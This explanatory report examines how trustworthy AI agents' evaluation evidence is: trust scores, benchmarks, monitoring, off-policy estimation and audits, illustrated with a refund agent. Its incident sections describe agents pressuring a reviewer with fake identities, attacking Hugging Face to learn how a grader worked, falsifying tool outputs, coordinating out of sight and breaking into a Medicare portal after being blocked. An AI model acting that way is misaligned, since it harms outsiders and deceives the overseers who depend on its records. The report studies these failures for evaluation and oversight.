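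AgentAudit also sorts runs into categories, which sometimes conflict with the scores. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, but its category was "unsafe compliance", meaning it understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5's run scored 30 and went into the category for agents that avoid harm only because they fail to understand the task. The categories may be wrong, since both models also got "unsafe compliance" on a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Either way, a reader who saw only the score of 91 would not know that the category conflicted with it.

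*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) rates single actions instead of whole agents. The software checks each proposed action against 170 rules before the agent takes it, and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". It also returns a confidence value, but it picks this from a few preset numbers according to which checks raised an alarm, so the value isn't a measured error rate.

Yang reports that the rules were 95.0% accurate on 300 scenarios. Yang labelled all 300, following a written guide, and used them to develop the rules. The result therefore shows how well the rules reproduce one person's judgements on cases that helped to shape them. A second set of 630 scenarios came later, but when one exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test, so Yang doesn't claim that the second result shows how the rules handle unseen cases.

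The accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. On the 300 scenarios, the rules alone let through 7 of 129 dangerous actions and flagged 3 of 133 safe ones. When a language model also reviewed everything the rules hadn't blocked, the system let through only one dangerous action but flagged 12 safe ones. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%, because the model's verdicts also differed from many of the other labels.

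Whether six fewer misses justify nine more false alarms depends partly on how common dangerous actions are. Almost half the test scenarios were dangerous. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous in real use, the second opinion would raise about 1,450 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous action it caught. An operator might accept that for an agent that can delete a production database, but probably not for one that formats documents.

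### One score for six sources

Pooling results from different data sets causes a similar problem. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that look for over-privilege, meaning tools or permissions an agent has but doesn't need for its task. It uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

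Zhao later reran the test and published the results by source. The scanner in the table combines five rules based on security guidance, and the baseline flags everything.

| Source | Basis of the labels | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two language models agree | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Two language models agree | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Two language models agree | 0.654 | 0.644 |
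| injecagent | Tool lists from an attack benchmark | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| sweagent | Tools left unused in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | Excess permissions added on purpose | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All six pooled | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

The pooled score of 0.654 is representative of only one source, mcp, where the scanner does slightly worse than flagging everything. Flagging everything scores well where excess permissions are common. Its F1 of 0.750 on injecagent implies that about 60% of the permissions there are excess, compared with about 8% on n8n.

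The scanner's best result, on injecagent, is its least informative. Every configuration in that source lists the tool the user needs first and the attacker's tools after it, so a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names, scores 1.000. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scores on this source measure how its builders put it together. A retailer that saw only the pooled figure couldn't discover this, or learn that the scanner might score closer to 0.41 than 0.96 on the retailer's own agent.

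### Why a formula can't add evidence

A trust score is calculated from measurements of an agent, so two agents with the same measurements get the same score. If none of the ten metrics tests for split refunds, no choice of weights will distinguish an agent that pays them from an otherwise identical agent that doesn't.

Combining measurements can also discard evidence. Let m be a full set of measurements, t the score calculated from it, and Λ(m) the likelihood ratio of the full set. The likelihood ratio of the score is then

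$$\Lambda(t) = \sum_{m \text{ with score } t} P(m \mid \text{adequate},\, t)\;\Lambda(m)$$

An aggregated score's likelihood ratio is an average over all the sets of component scores that produce it, so it lies between the lowest and highest of their ratios. Suppose a set of ten 90s has a ratio of 0.2, and a set of nine 96s and a 36 for security has a ratio of 5. Starting from even odds, the first set would lower the probability of inadequacy to 17% and the second would raise it to 83%. If 90% of adequate agents with a score of 90 have the first set and 10% have the second, the score alone has a ratio of 0.68 and lowers the probability to 40%.

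Reanalyzing old runs can recover evidence that the original score left out, provided somebody saved it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) leaves the benchmark's score unchanged and reports four checks beside it. Three use saved files to check whether the benchmark's grading logic supports the result, whether the agent earned its pass through traceable work, and whether its claim to have finished was true. The fourth checks whether the result is stable, which required running the tasks again.

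One study tested five agent configurations on 108 tasks. Every model passed some runs with no traceable work behind them and sometimes falsely claimed completion. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of tasks changed score bands across five runs. A small difference between two agents' scores could easily come from this variation.

### Ten metrics from one judge

Averaging metrics reduces random error because independent errors partly cancel. If ten metrics each have an independent random error of 10 points, their mean has an error of about 3.2 points.

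The errors are unlikely to be independent if the same language model judges several of the metrics. A judge that overrates a confident tone may raise the scores for planning, alignment and tool faithfulness together. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the mean would have an error of about 7.4, and the ten metrics would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones by the design-effect formula used earlier for reworded tests.

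AgentAudit's confidence values are vulnerable to the same problem, because they depend partly on agreement between the fixed checks and the language-model judges. Judges with the same blind spot will agree, and the confidence will be high.

In the AgentAudit experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 45 runs, including its own nine, and ranked first. This doesn't prove that the judge was biased, and Nag and colleagues disclose the arrangement. A second judge from another company and a sample of human labels would help show whether Sonnet favored its own runs.

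*CatchBench* has an extreme case. For 661 of its configurations, it counted a permission as excess only if two particular models both flagged it. Either model would therefore appear to find every excess permission when tested against those labels, regardless of which permissions were really excess. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues tested a third model that had not done any of the labelling. It scored 0.695 overall, compared with 0.648 for the scanner on the same configurations. They warn that even agreement between models from different companies may reflect shared preferences.

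### A profile in place of one number

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in agent systems, recommends publishing a breakdown by category with any composite score. Rabanser and colleagues go further and separate reliability from task success altogether. Their study, which grew from 14 models in an earlier version to 15, uses twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
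- Robustness: how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a constraint and how serious the violations are.

Overall reliability, like consistency, lagged behind accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks.

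The separate measurements moved in different directions. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate much better than before, but on GAIA, some of the newest models' confidence scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A retailer that wants staff to check doubtful refunds needs scores that separate the two. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which refunds to check.

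The newest models also broke fewer safety constraints, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. A retailer would want to know this and couldn't learn it from an overall reliability score.

Rabanser and colleagues do calculate an overall score, as the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. They keep safety out of it because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still average well. Their safety figure has a milder form of the same weakness:

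$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent with grave violations in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent with minor violations in 4%. If a grave violation costs the retailer 1,000 times as much as a minor one, the retailer needs separate counts of grave and minor violations.

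### Optimising for the score

A vendor whose sales depend on a score has a reason to look for the easiest way to raise it. Suppose an agent scores 36 on security and 80 on AgentAudit's other nine metrics. Raising security to 96 would add 4.8 points to the composite. Raising both instruction integrity and tool correctness from 80 to 96 would add the same amount and might be far easier. The cap creates an even stranger incentive, because agent B could gain about 61 points by raising its security score from 29 to 30.

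*AgentTrust* shows that a higher score can mean little in practice. Many of its test scenarios use invented web addresses such as evil.com, and adding four rules that recognise such names raises accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%. Real attackers don't use such obvious names. Yang leaves these rules out of the version for actual use and treats 95.0% as the main result, but a vendor might keep the rules and report 97.0%.

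This can happen without cheating. If developers fix whatever the test finds and rerun it, the score will rise even if the fixes work only on the tested cases. Rabanser and colleagues warn that gaming their metrics in this way could create a false sense of security. The retailer can measure the effect by writing new tests that the vendor hasn't seen and comparing the two scores.

### What scores are good for

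A marketplace that lists 500 agents with ten metrics each has 5,000 numbers. A composite score can reduce the list to 20 agents that deserve a closer look, even if its weights are crude. The marketplace should then test those 20 again, because choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If 20 agents all had a true score of 80 and the measurements had a random error of 5 points, the highest measured score would be about 89.

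A score can also show how one agent changes over time, as long as the tasks, weights and judge stay the same. If the refund agent falls from 90 to 82 after an update, the retailer should look at the separate metrics before deciding to keep the update. The retailer should also set an alarm on each metric, because the mean would stay at 90 if an update turned agent A into agent B.

These uses need only a rough link between the score and the agent's quality. But to let an agent issue refunds because it scored 90, the retailer needs evidence that agents with such scores later cause fewer incidents, in deployments that weren't used to design the score. Neither Nag and colleagues nor Yang tested for this.

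Suppose researchers scored 1,000 agents, fixed the formula, and then had people who didn't know the scores record serious incidents for six months. Twenty of the 500 agents that scored 90 or more had an incident, as did 60 of the other 500. A score of at least 90 would have a likelihood ratio of 0.48 and would lower the probability of an incident from 8% to 4%. The retailer could use that figure, at least for agents and work similar to those in the study.

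The score would also have to predict incidents better than something simpler, such as the pass rate or the worst single metric. In a set of coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, failed runs tended to be short. Adding information about how the steps depended on each other seemed to improve failure detection by 0.147 in AUROC over a crude model of run length, but the improvement vanished (−0.005) when the comparison was with a more flexible model of run length.

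Incident counts can also make a useful score look worthless if researchers don't record what work the agents did and how closely operators supervised them. Operators may give high-scoring agents the riskiest work, or supervise low-scoring ones so closely that little goes wrong.

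## Evidence from deployed agents

Testers invented every request in the tests described so far. Once the refund agent is deployed, it gets requests from real customers, including the wording from the forum and anything else the testers didn't think of. Thieves have real money to gain, so they may try harder than a paid tester. Deployment also provides far more trials. The retailer needs about 3,000 trials without a wrongful payment to conclude that the rate of such payments is below one in 1,000, and it receives that many requests in nine days.

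Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings that weren't tested. Monitoring an agent in real use avoids that problem and may also expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

But customers' requests don't come with known correct answers. If the agent handles 10,000 requests and the retailer knows of no wrongful refund, the retailer still can't count all 10,000 as handled correctly, because nobody checked most of them. The value of this evidence depends on how the retailer releases the agent and looks for failures.

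### Starting small

In a limited release, the operator gives the agent a small part of the work and adds more as results come in. The retailer might first have the agent recommend decisions on 1,000 requests while employees make the real ones. It could then let the agent decide a random 5% of requests, or 500 a month, with a limit of $50 per refund. Even if all 500 refunds were wrongful, the retailer would lose at most $25,000 a month, compared with $2 million for 10,000 refunds of $200.

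Because the requests are chosen at random, the retailer can compare the agent's 5% directly with the 95% that employees handle. If employees chose which requests to hand over, they would probably keep the strange ones, and the agent would look better than it is.

A clean result at this stage may not hold at the next. A $50 refund may not be worth a thief's time, and few people will share tricks for fooling an agent that only one customer in 20 deals with. Some losses also arrive late. If cardholders have 60 days to dispute a payment, a two-week stage will end before most disputes come in. The retailer should therefore decide beforehand how long each stage lasts and which results would stop the release.

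### Finding the failures

A monitor is a program or person that reviews the agent's actions as they happen or afterwards. It may catch many failures, but calculating a failure rate from that number requires knowing what share it misses.

The simplest remedy is a random sample. Suppose employees fully investigate 500 random requests from March, using the payment processor's records as well as the agent's log, and find two wrongful refunds. The estimated rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or between five and 144 wrongful refunds for the month. Investigating only the requests that the monitor flags would find more failures per hour of work, but it wouldn't produce this estimate.

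The retailer can also estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose the monitor finds 30 wrongful refunds, customers' complaints reveal 20, and 12 are in both groups. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 that customers complained about, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all wrongful refunds, there were about 50, and about 12 are still undiscovered. This assumes that a refund missed by one method is no more likely than others to be missed by the other. If a theft looks like an ordinary refund and the account's owner never checks the account, both methods will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

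After a serious failure, an incident review reconstructs what the agent saw and did, and which safeguards were working. The retailer can then search old records for similar cases and write new tests. A review can explain one failure well without showing how common such failures are.

### Using an old log to judge a new version

The retailer can also sometimes use the deployment log to estimate how a new version of the agent would have performed. Replay can't do this because it only reruns the rules. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged conversations that the new version would have been more likely than the old one to produce.

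Let b be the behavioural policy that produced the log, π the new one, and $L_i$ the loss from conversation i. With n conversations, the estimated average loss under the new policy is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)L_i$$

where the product runs over every decision t in the conversation. Suppose 1,000 customers sent a photograph of a damaged item, and the agent made one decision about each.

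| Action | Old version | New version | Weight | Logged cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 800 | $4 |
| Ask for another photograph | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 200 | $1 |

The old version lost $3.40 per request on average. The estimate for the new one is (800 × 0.5 × $4 + 200 × 3 × $1)/1,000 = $2.20. The method works because each action appears in the log in proportion to b, the old version's probability of choosing it. Multiplying by π/b replaces that probability with π, the new version's.

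Now suppose the new version pays 40% of the time, asks for another photograph 40% of the time, and refunds the customer's whole order in the remaining 20%. The old version never refunded a whole order in this situation, so the log contains no examples to weight. The estimate is (800 × 0.5 × $4 + 200 × 2 × $1)/1,000 = $2.00, as if refunding whole orders cost nothing, and a log of a million requests from the old version would give the same figure. If refunding a whole order actually costs $15 on average, the new version loses $5.00 per request and is worse than the old one.

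The problem can be detected here from the weights, which should average about 1 but average 0.8 because a fifth of the new version's behaviour is missing from the log. The retailer could have prepared for this by having the old version refund the whole order in a random 1% of cases. The log would then contain about ten such refunds, each with a weight of 20, which would allow a very noisy estimate.

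Large weights are a problem even when no action is missing. In the table, the uneven weights make the 1,000 cases about as informative as 500 cases from the new version. If a conversation has ten decisions, each twice as likely under the new version, its weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so that one conversation can dominate the result. Li and colleagues compared several estimators on a small navigation puzzle in which the correct answer was about 3. The estimator that multiplies the ratios step by step had a typical error of about 3 with 100 logged runs and about 41 with 200.

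The retailer also needs to know the probabilities. It can estimate π by giving the new version the same situation many times. It can estimate b the same way if it kept the old version; otherwise, it needs to have recorded the probabilities at the time.

### Sending tests where the log is thin

If the log can't answer a question, the retailer has to run new tests, and it should run them where the log is weakest. The method that Li and colleagues propose, called CAD, chooses such tests automatically. It avoids the long product by using one ratio for each pair of situation and action. Let d(s,a) be the share of the new policy's steps that fall on a pair (with later steps counting for less), and q(s,a) the pair's share of the combined log and tests. CAD tries to minimise

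$$\Psi = \sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

Ψ is 1 if the data match the new policy perfectly, and it grows without limit if the new policy often does something that the data hardly contain. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimator's mean squared error is at most a constant times Ψ/n.

For the two actions in the table, Ψ is 2. Suppose the retailer can run 250 extra tests. If it runs the new version, about 100 tests will end in a payment and 150 in a request for another photograph, which lowers Ψ to about 1.51. If the agent instead requests another photograph in all 250 tests, Ψ falls to 1.25, because the log already contains many payments and more of them add little.

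Real agents can't jump to any situation a tester wants. To see how an agent treats a third refund request within an hour, somebody has to make the first two. CAD therefore chooses only among patterns of visits that the environment allows, in a repeated cycle:

1. Estimate from the data how each action leads from one situation to the next.
2. Predict which situations and actions the new policy would reach.
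3. Find the reachable tests that lower Ψ most, and run a batch of them.
4. Add the results to the data and start again.

Li and colleagues used three rounds and compared CAD with simpler choices. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Logged runs | Extra tests | Log alone | Random or partly random actions | New policy's own actions | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
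| Navigation puzzle | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 1,000 | 50 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Simulated driving with real traffic logs | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

On the navigation puzzle, five well-chosen tests reduced the error far more than five random ones. With more tests, CAD's advantage over simply running the new policy almost vanished on the puzzle but grew on the landing task with 2,000 logged runs. After 200 tests on the landing task, the error was about 2.5 for CAD and 7.6 for simply running the new policy. The correct answer on that task was about 14, so an error of 5.3 is still large. In one of the seven driving set-ups, simply running the new policy gave a slightly smaller error than CAD.

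None of these agents was a language model. The driving study reduced traffic to 40 groups of situations and 25 groups of actions, and nobody has shown how to sort customers' conversations into groups that work as well. CAD also estimates an average, so an agent that usually saves a few dollars but very rarely loses a large sum may look fine. Li and colleagues leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work. Comparing what the new version does with what the log contains before choosing tests is their simplest idea, and probably the most useful one for the refund agent.

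### A cyber test that reached real people

Several incidents in 2026 show how incomplete the evidence from testing can be. They happened during tests run by developers and evaluators, but the agents reached real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

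Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) contained such an action. These percentages are not reliable failure rates because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were also part of one long effort by one agent.

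AISI designed the exercise to measure hacking ability. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

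The behaviour began on 25 July and went undetected until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It stopped everything within about an hour of the alert, then searched all 122 runs so it could report both the number of cases and the number of runs searched.

It's unclear from the records whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. AISI also says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The exercise shows that these models can behave this way without anyone prompting them to, but it doesn't show how often customer-service agents with four tools would.

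### An attack its developer did not notice

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills under reduced safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

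Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents on those tasks looked for a way to deceive the scoring program, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents also believed the program would check their records to see how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. A high score on this test would therefore have been weak evidence of hacking skill, since an agent could have got one by cheating.

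Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test could continue. An internal team had seen an agent using such a board a month before the alarm. Yet according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The monitor had detected a real problem, but the people who responded didn't recognise how serious it was.

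METR had unusually good access, with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later added nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check for gaps, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one.

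Even so, METR found that the agents had interfered with the records by falsifying tool outputs in at least 96 transcripts. All of these were small experiments, but METR's search missed some cases it already knew about, and METR couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of them.

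The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its evidence came from 7 July or later. It didn't examine how training produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder lists all three among the questions METR wants such investigations to answer. The evidence did support some reassurance. Mallen told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue goals that extend far beyond those tasks.

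### A breach found eight weeks later

The failure that took longest to find happened in an internal test, when OpenAI asked an agent an ordinary research question about public spending on medicine. On 19 June, after a website blocked its access to some data, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and read files that weren't public. The agent had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models.

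Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the Australian government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of old test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

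This wasn't a hacking test, so OpenAI had less reason to expect an attack. If a test scores only the answer to a research question, an agent may get full marks even if it used figures it had no permission to read.

The Australian government hadn't detected the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would ask why. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

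OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. That is useful, but it came from the company whose agent broke in. Services Australia checked its own logs, which are the right kind of second record, for anything the agent had done that the email didn't mention.

### Why incidents can't simply be counted

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. Dividing that number by the billions of runs the company had reviewed would give a tiny but unreliable failure rate. Most of those runs may have had no chance to harm an outsider, and nobody knows how many failures the review missed. A single incident can also involve hundreds of agents, as the one at Hugging Face did.

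The number of reported incidents depends on how hard people look for them and whether they disclose what they find. If two retailers each report five wrongful refunds in March, but one found them by investigating 500 random requests and the other waited for complaints, the second probably has the larger problem. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore appear to become more dangerous. Disclosure also varies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a wiki only after Reuters had published a story about it. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting such behaviour in training, testing or deployment. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which would make counts more comparable but wouldn't reveal undetected failures.

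Agents also change while their operators collect evidence. If the retailer updates its agent every month, a clean year covers twelve different policies. The 120,000 requests provide some evidence about the average version, but at most 10,000 of them involved the current one. Changing the rules or the available tools has the same effect as updating the agent.

Waiting is an especially poor way to learn about rare, severe harm. Suppose one request in a million leads to a loss of $1 million. At 10,000 requests a month, the retailer should expect to wait more than eight years for the first such loss. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million requests without such a loss, which would take 25 years. Many retailers could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, but if they all used the same model, a newly discovered trick could work against all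 of them at once.

Near misses happen more often than losses, so the retailer can learn from them sooner. Suppose the agent attempts a ruinous payment once in 1,000 requests, the payment system wrongly lets through one in 100 of those attempts, and employees then miss one in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one loss per million requests. The retailer would see about ten attempts a month, and it could submit fake payments to measure how often the payment system and employees fail to stop them.

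The multiplication is valid only if employees miss one in ten of the payments that get past the payment system. Those payments may be much harder to spot than the fake ones. If a thief who can fool the payment system can always fool the employees too, the retailer should expect a $1 million loss every ten months.

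## Independent audits and the combined case for adequacy

The retailer's own staff could produce all the evidence described so far. They can write the tests, hire the red team and investigate the complaints, and some of them will want the agent to pass. An insurer that covers the retailer against fraud can't easily tell whether the staff chose an easy test. In an independent audit, someone outside the retailer does the checking and signs the conclusion.

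### What an audit adds to a test

An auditor has to decide whether test results, such as 300 correct refunds out of 300, justify a conclusion that other people will rely on. ISAE 3000, the assurance standard that Zhao adapted for auditable claims, sets conditions for making that decision. It applies to subjects other than past financial statements, so it can cover an agent's refunds.

Under the standard, the retailer is responsible for the agent, a separate auditor examines it, and the insurer uses the auditor's conclusion. Before starting, the auditor needs suitable criteria, meaning ones that are reliable, neutral, understandable, and relevant and complete enough for the insurer's decision. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is unsuitable because two careful auditors could apply it to the same refunds and disagree. They could instead check whether a person approved every refund above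 $200 before the agent paid it. The auditor then has to collect enough evidence from trustworthy sources.

The auditor also states a level of assurance in the conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to write that, in the auditor's opinion, the refunds complied with the rules in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and writes that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. This is a null result, so its weight depends on how hard the auditor looked. Neither level corresponds to a probability, and the insurer can't turn "reasonable assurance" into a likelihood ratio without knowing how often such auditors miss violations.

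The word "material" allows some exceptions. An auditor who finds one unapproved $205 refund among thousands might still give a clean opinion, although under Zhao's decision rule that refund would contradict the claim. If the records are too poor for the auditor to reach a conclusion, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, which resembles Zhao's "undecidable".

### Whether a control is well designed and whether it works

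Companies that run payroll or store data for others get the same questions from hundreds of customers, so they commission one audit and give all of them the report. In the United States this is often a SOC 2 report. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the company's controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

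The retailer's approval step is a control. An auditor assesses its design by asking whether it would stop unapproved refunds above $200 if it worked as intended, and its operation by checking what it did in practice. The n8n workflows described earlier, which carried out an action after someone clicked Reject, might pass a careless design review but would fail a test of operation.

Suppose the agent paid 400 refunds above $200 between January and June. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds an approval for each. By the same 95% convention as before, up to 18 of the 400 could still lack an approval. If a single exception would refute the claim, the auditor therefore needs to check every payment. Sampling made sense when auditors had to pull paper files, but a computer can match all 400 payments to approvals in seconds.

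Agents also change faster than the usual audit period. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the certifier AIUC, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. If the retailer updates its agent monthly, some versions will still come and go without a test. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance.)

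The retailer also rents its language model from another company. An auditor can include that company's controls in the report or carve them out, leaving them outside the opinion. With a carve-out, the supplier could replace the model in April and the retailer's approval controls would still pass for the whole six months, even though the behavioural policy had changed halfway through.

### A clean opinion on an inadequate rule

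An auditor who checks payments against version 4 of the refund rules will find nothing wrong with the thief's three refunds in March, because each followed an identity check and was too small to need approval. If the other refunds also follow the rules, the auditor should give an unqualified opinion, which would be correct even though the rules are inadequate.

An opinion on design could have exposed the gap, but only if the retailer had chosen the right objective. The approval step is well designed if the objective is "a person approves every payment above $200", but badly designed if it is "no order receives more than $200 in refunds without a person's approval". Under the second objective, the auditor should report the flaw even if no theft has occurred. The insurer should therefore read the objective before the opinion.

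ISAE 3000 gives an auditor some grounds to object to a poor objective, because criteria are incomplete if they omit something that would affect the reader's decision. But the auditor would need to think of split refunds without help from the standard.

Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Narrow scope may also have been a problem in New York City, where a 2021 law requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the law appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. The center, a civil liberties group in Washington, adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

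### What outside evaluators can examine

Some claims need more access than an auditor will get. Seth and Sankarapu tried to show how common this is by examining 21 laws, codes and frameworks, which they call instruments. Seventeen are national or international instruments published since 2019, from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four serve as comparisons. For each one they compared two levels of access:

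- A is the level that the instrument's accepted evidence assumes.
- V is the highest level that outside evaluators such as METR and AISI routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, leaving out one-off arrangements.

Both use a five-step scale. At the lowest step, an evaluator can only query the model. The next three steps add documents, then internal data such as activations, then full access to the weights and training data. The top step is verification by a state. The "audit gap" is the distance from V up to A.

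| Code | Rule | Instruments | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | V is at least as high as A | None entirely; one is part green, part amber | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | V is lower than A, but special access arrangements could close the gap | 16 | Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| Red | V is lower than A, and no method in wide use closes the gap | 3 | Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the EU AI Act; California's SB-53; its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047 |
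| No code | | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

(The discussion of the matrix mentions four red rows, but it seems to count SB-1047 twice.)

The codes don't follow mechanically from the rule. Eight of the amber instruments assume only query access to the model, which evaluators already have, so the rule as written would make them green. SB-53 and Article 55 have identical entries for access, but one is red and the other amber. SB-53 got its code because the law accepts developers' own reports on catastrophic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu argue that nobody could verify the claims in those reports from the model's behaviour and documents alone. The matrix is more useful as 21 judgements about which claims outsiders can check than as a measurement of access.

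Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, because V depends on what evaluators ought to be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. A red code doesn't mean a law is badly written or that companies break it. They also recoded the five most doubtful amber rows, and the overall result didn't change. But the recoding kept their main premise, that behavioural tests can't establish the absence of a hidden objective, so anyone who rejects that premise will learn little from this check.

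Singapore's framework did best because it mostly requires things that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. The retailer can also keep its claims measurable by leaving out "the agent has no hidden goals".

For developers who do need to make such claims, Seth and Sankarapu sketch an audit of internal evidence. The verifier sets minimum scores in advance and reproduces the developer's analyses on a sealed computer, so the developer never hands over the model. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the reproduction fails. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest. A probe can meet one of their minimums, an AUROC of at least 0.95, and still miss most deceptive runs at a strict threshold, as the probe in *AgentDecept* did.

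### Assessing models before their release

An audit at release may come too late, because leading developers first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. The 2026 breaches described earlier happened during developers' and evaluators' own tests, which an audit of a public product wouldn't cover.

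METR has been trying to assess whole companies instead. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says this access allowed METR to put a bound on risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR thinks periodic assessments of this kind are much more promising than examining one model on the day of its release.

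In October 2026 METR set out what the next assessments should cover. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with it to produce and share evidence on three subjects:

- Alignment: what a developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment.
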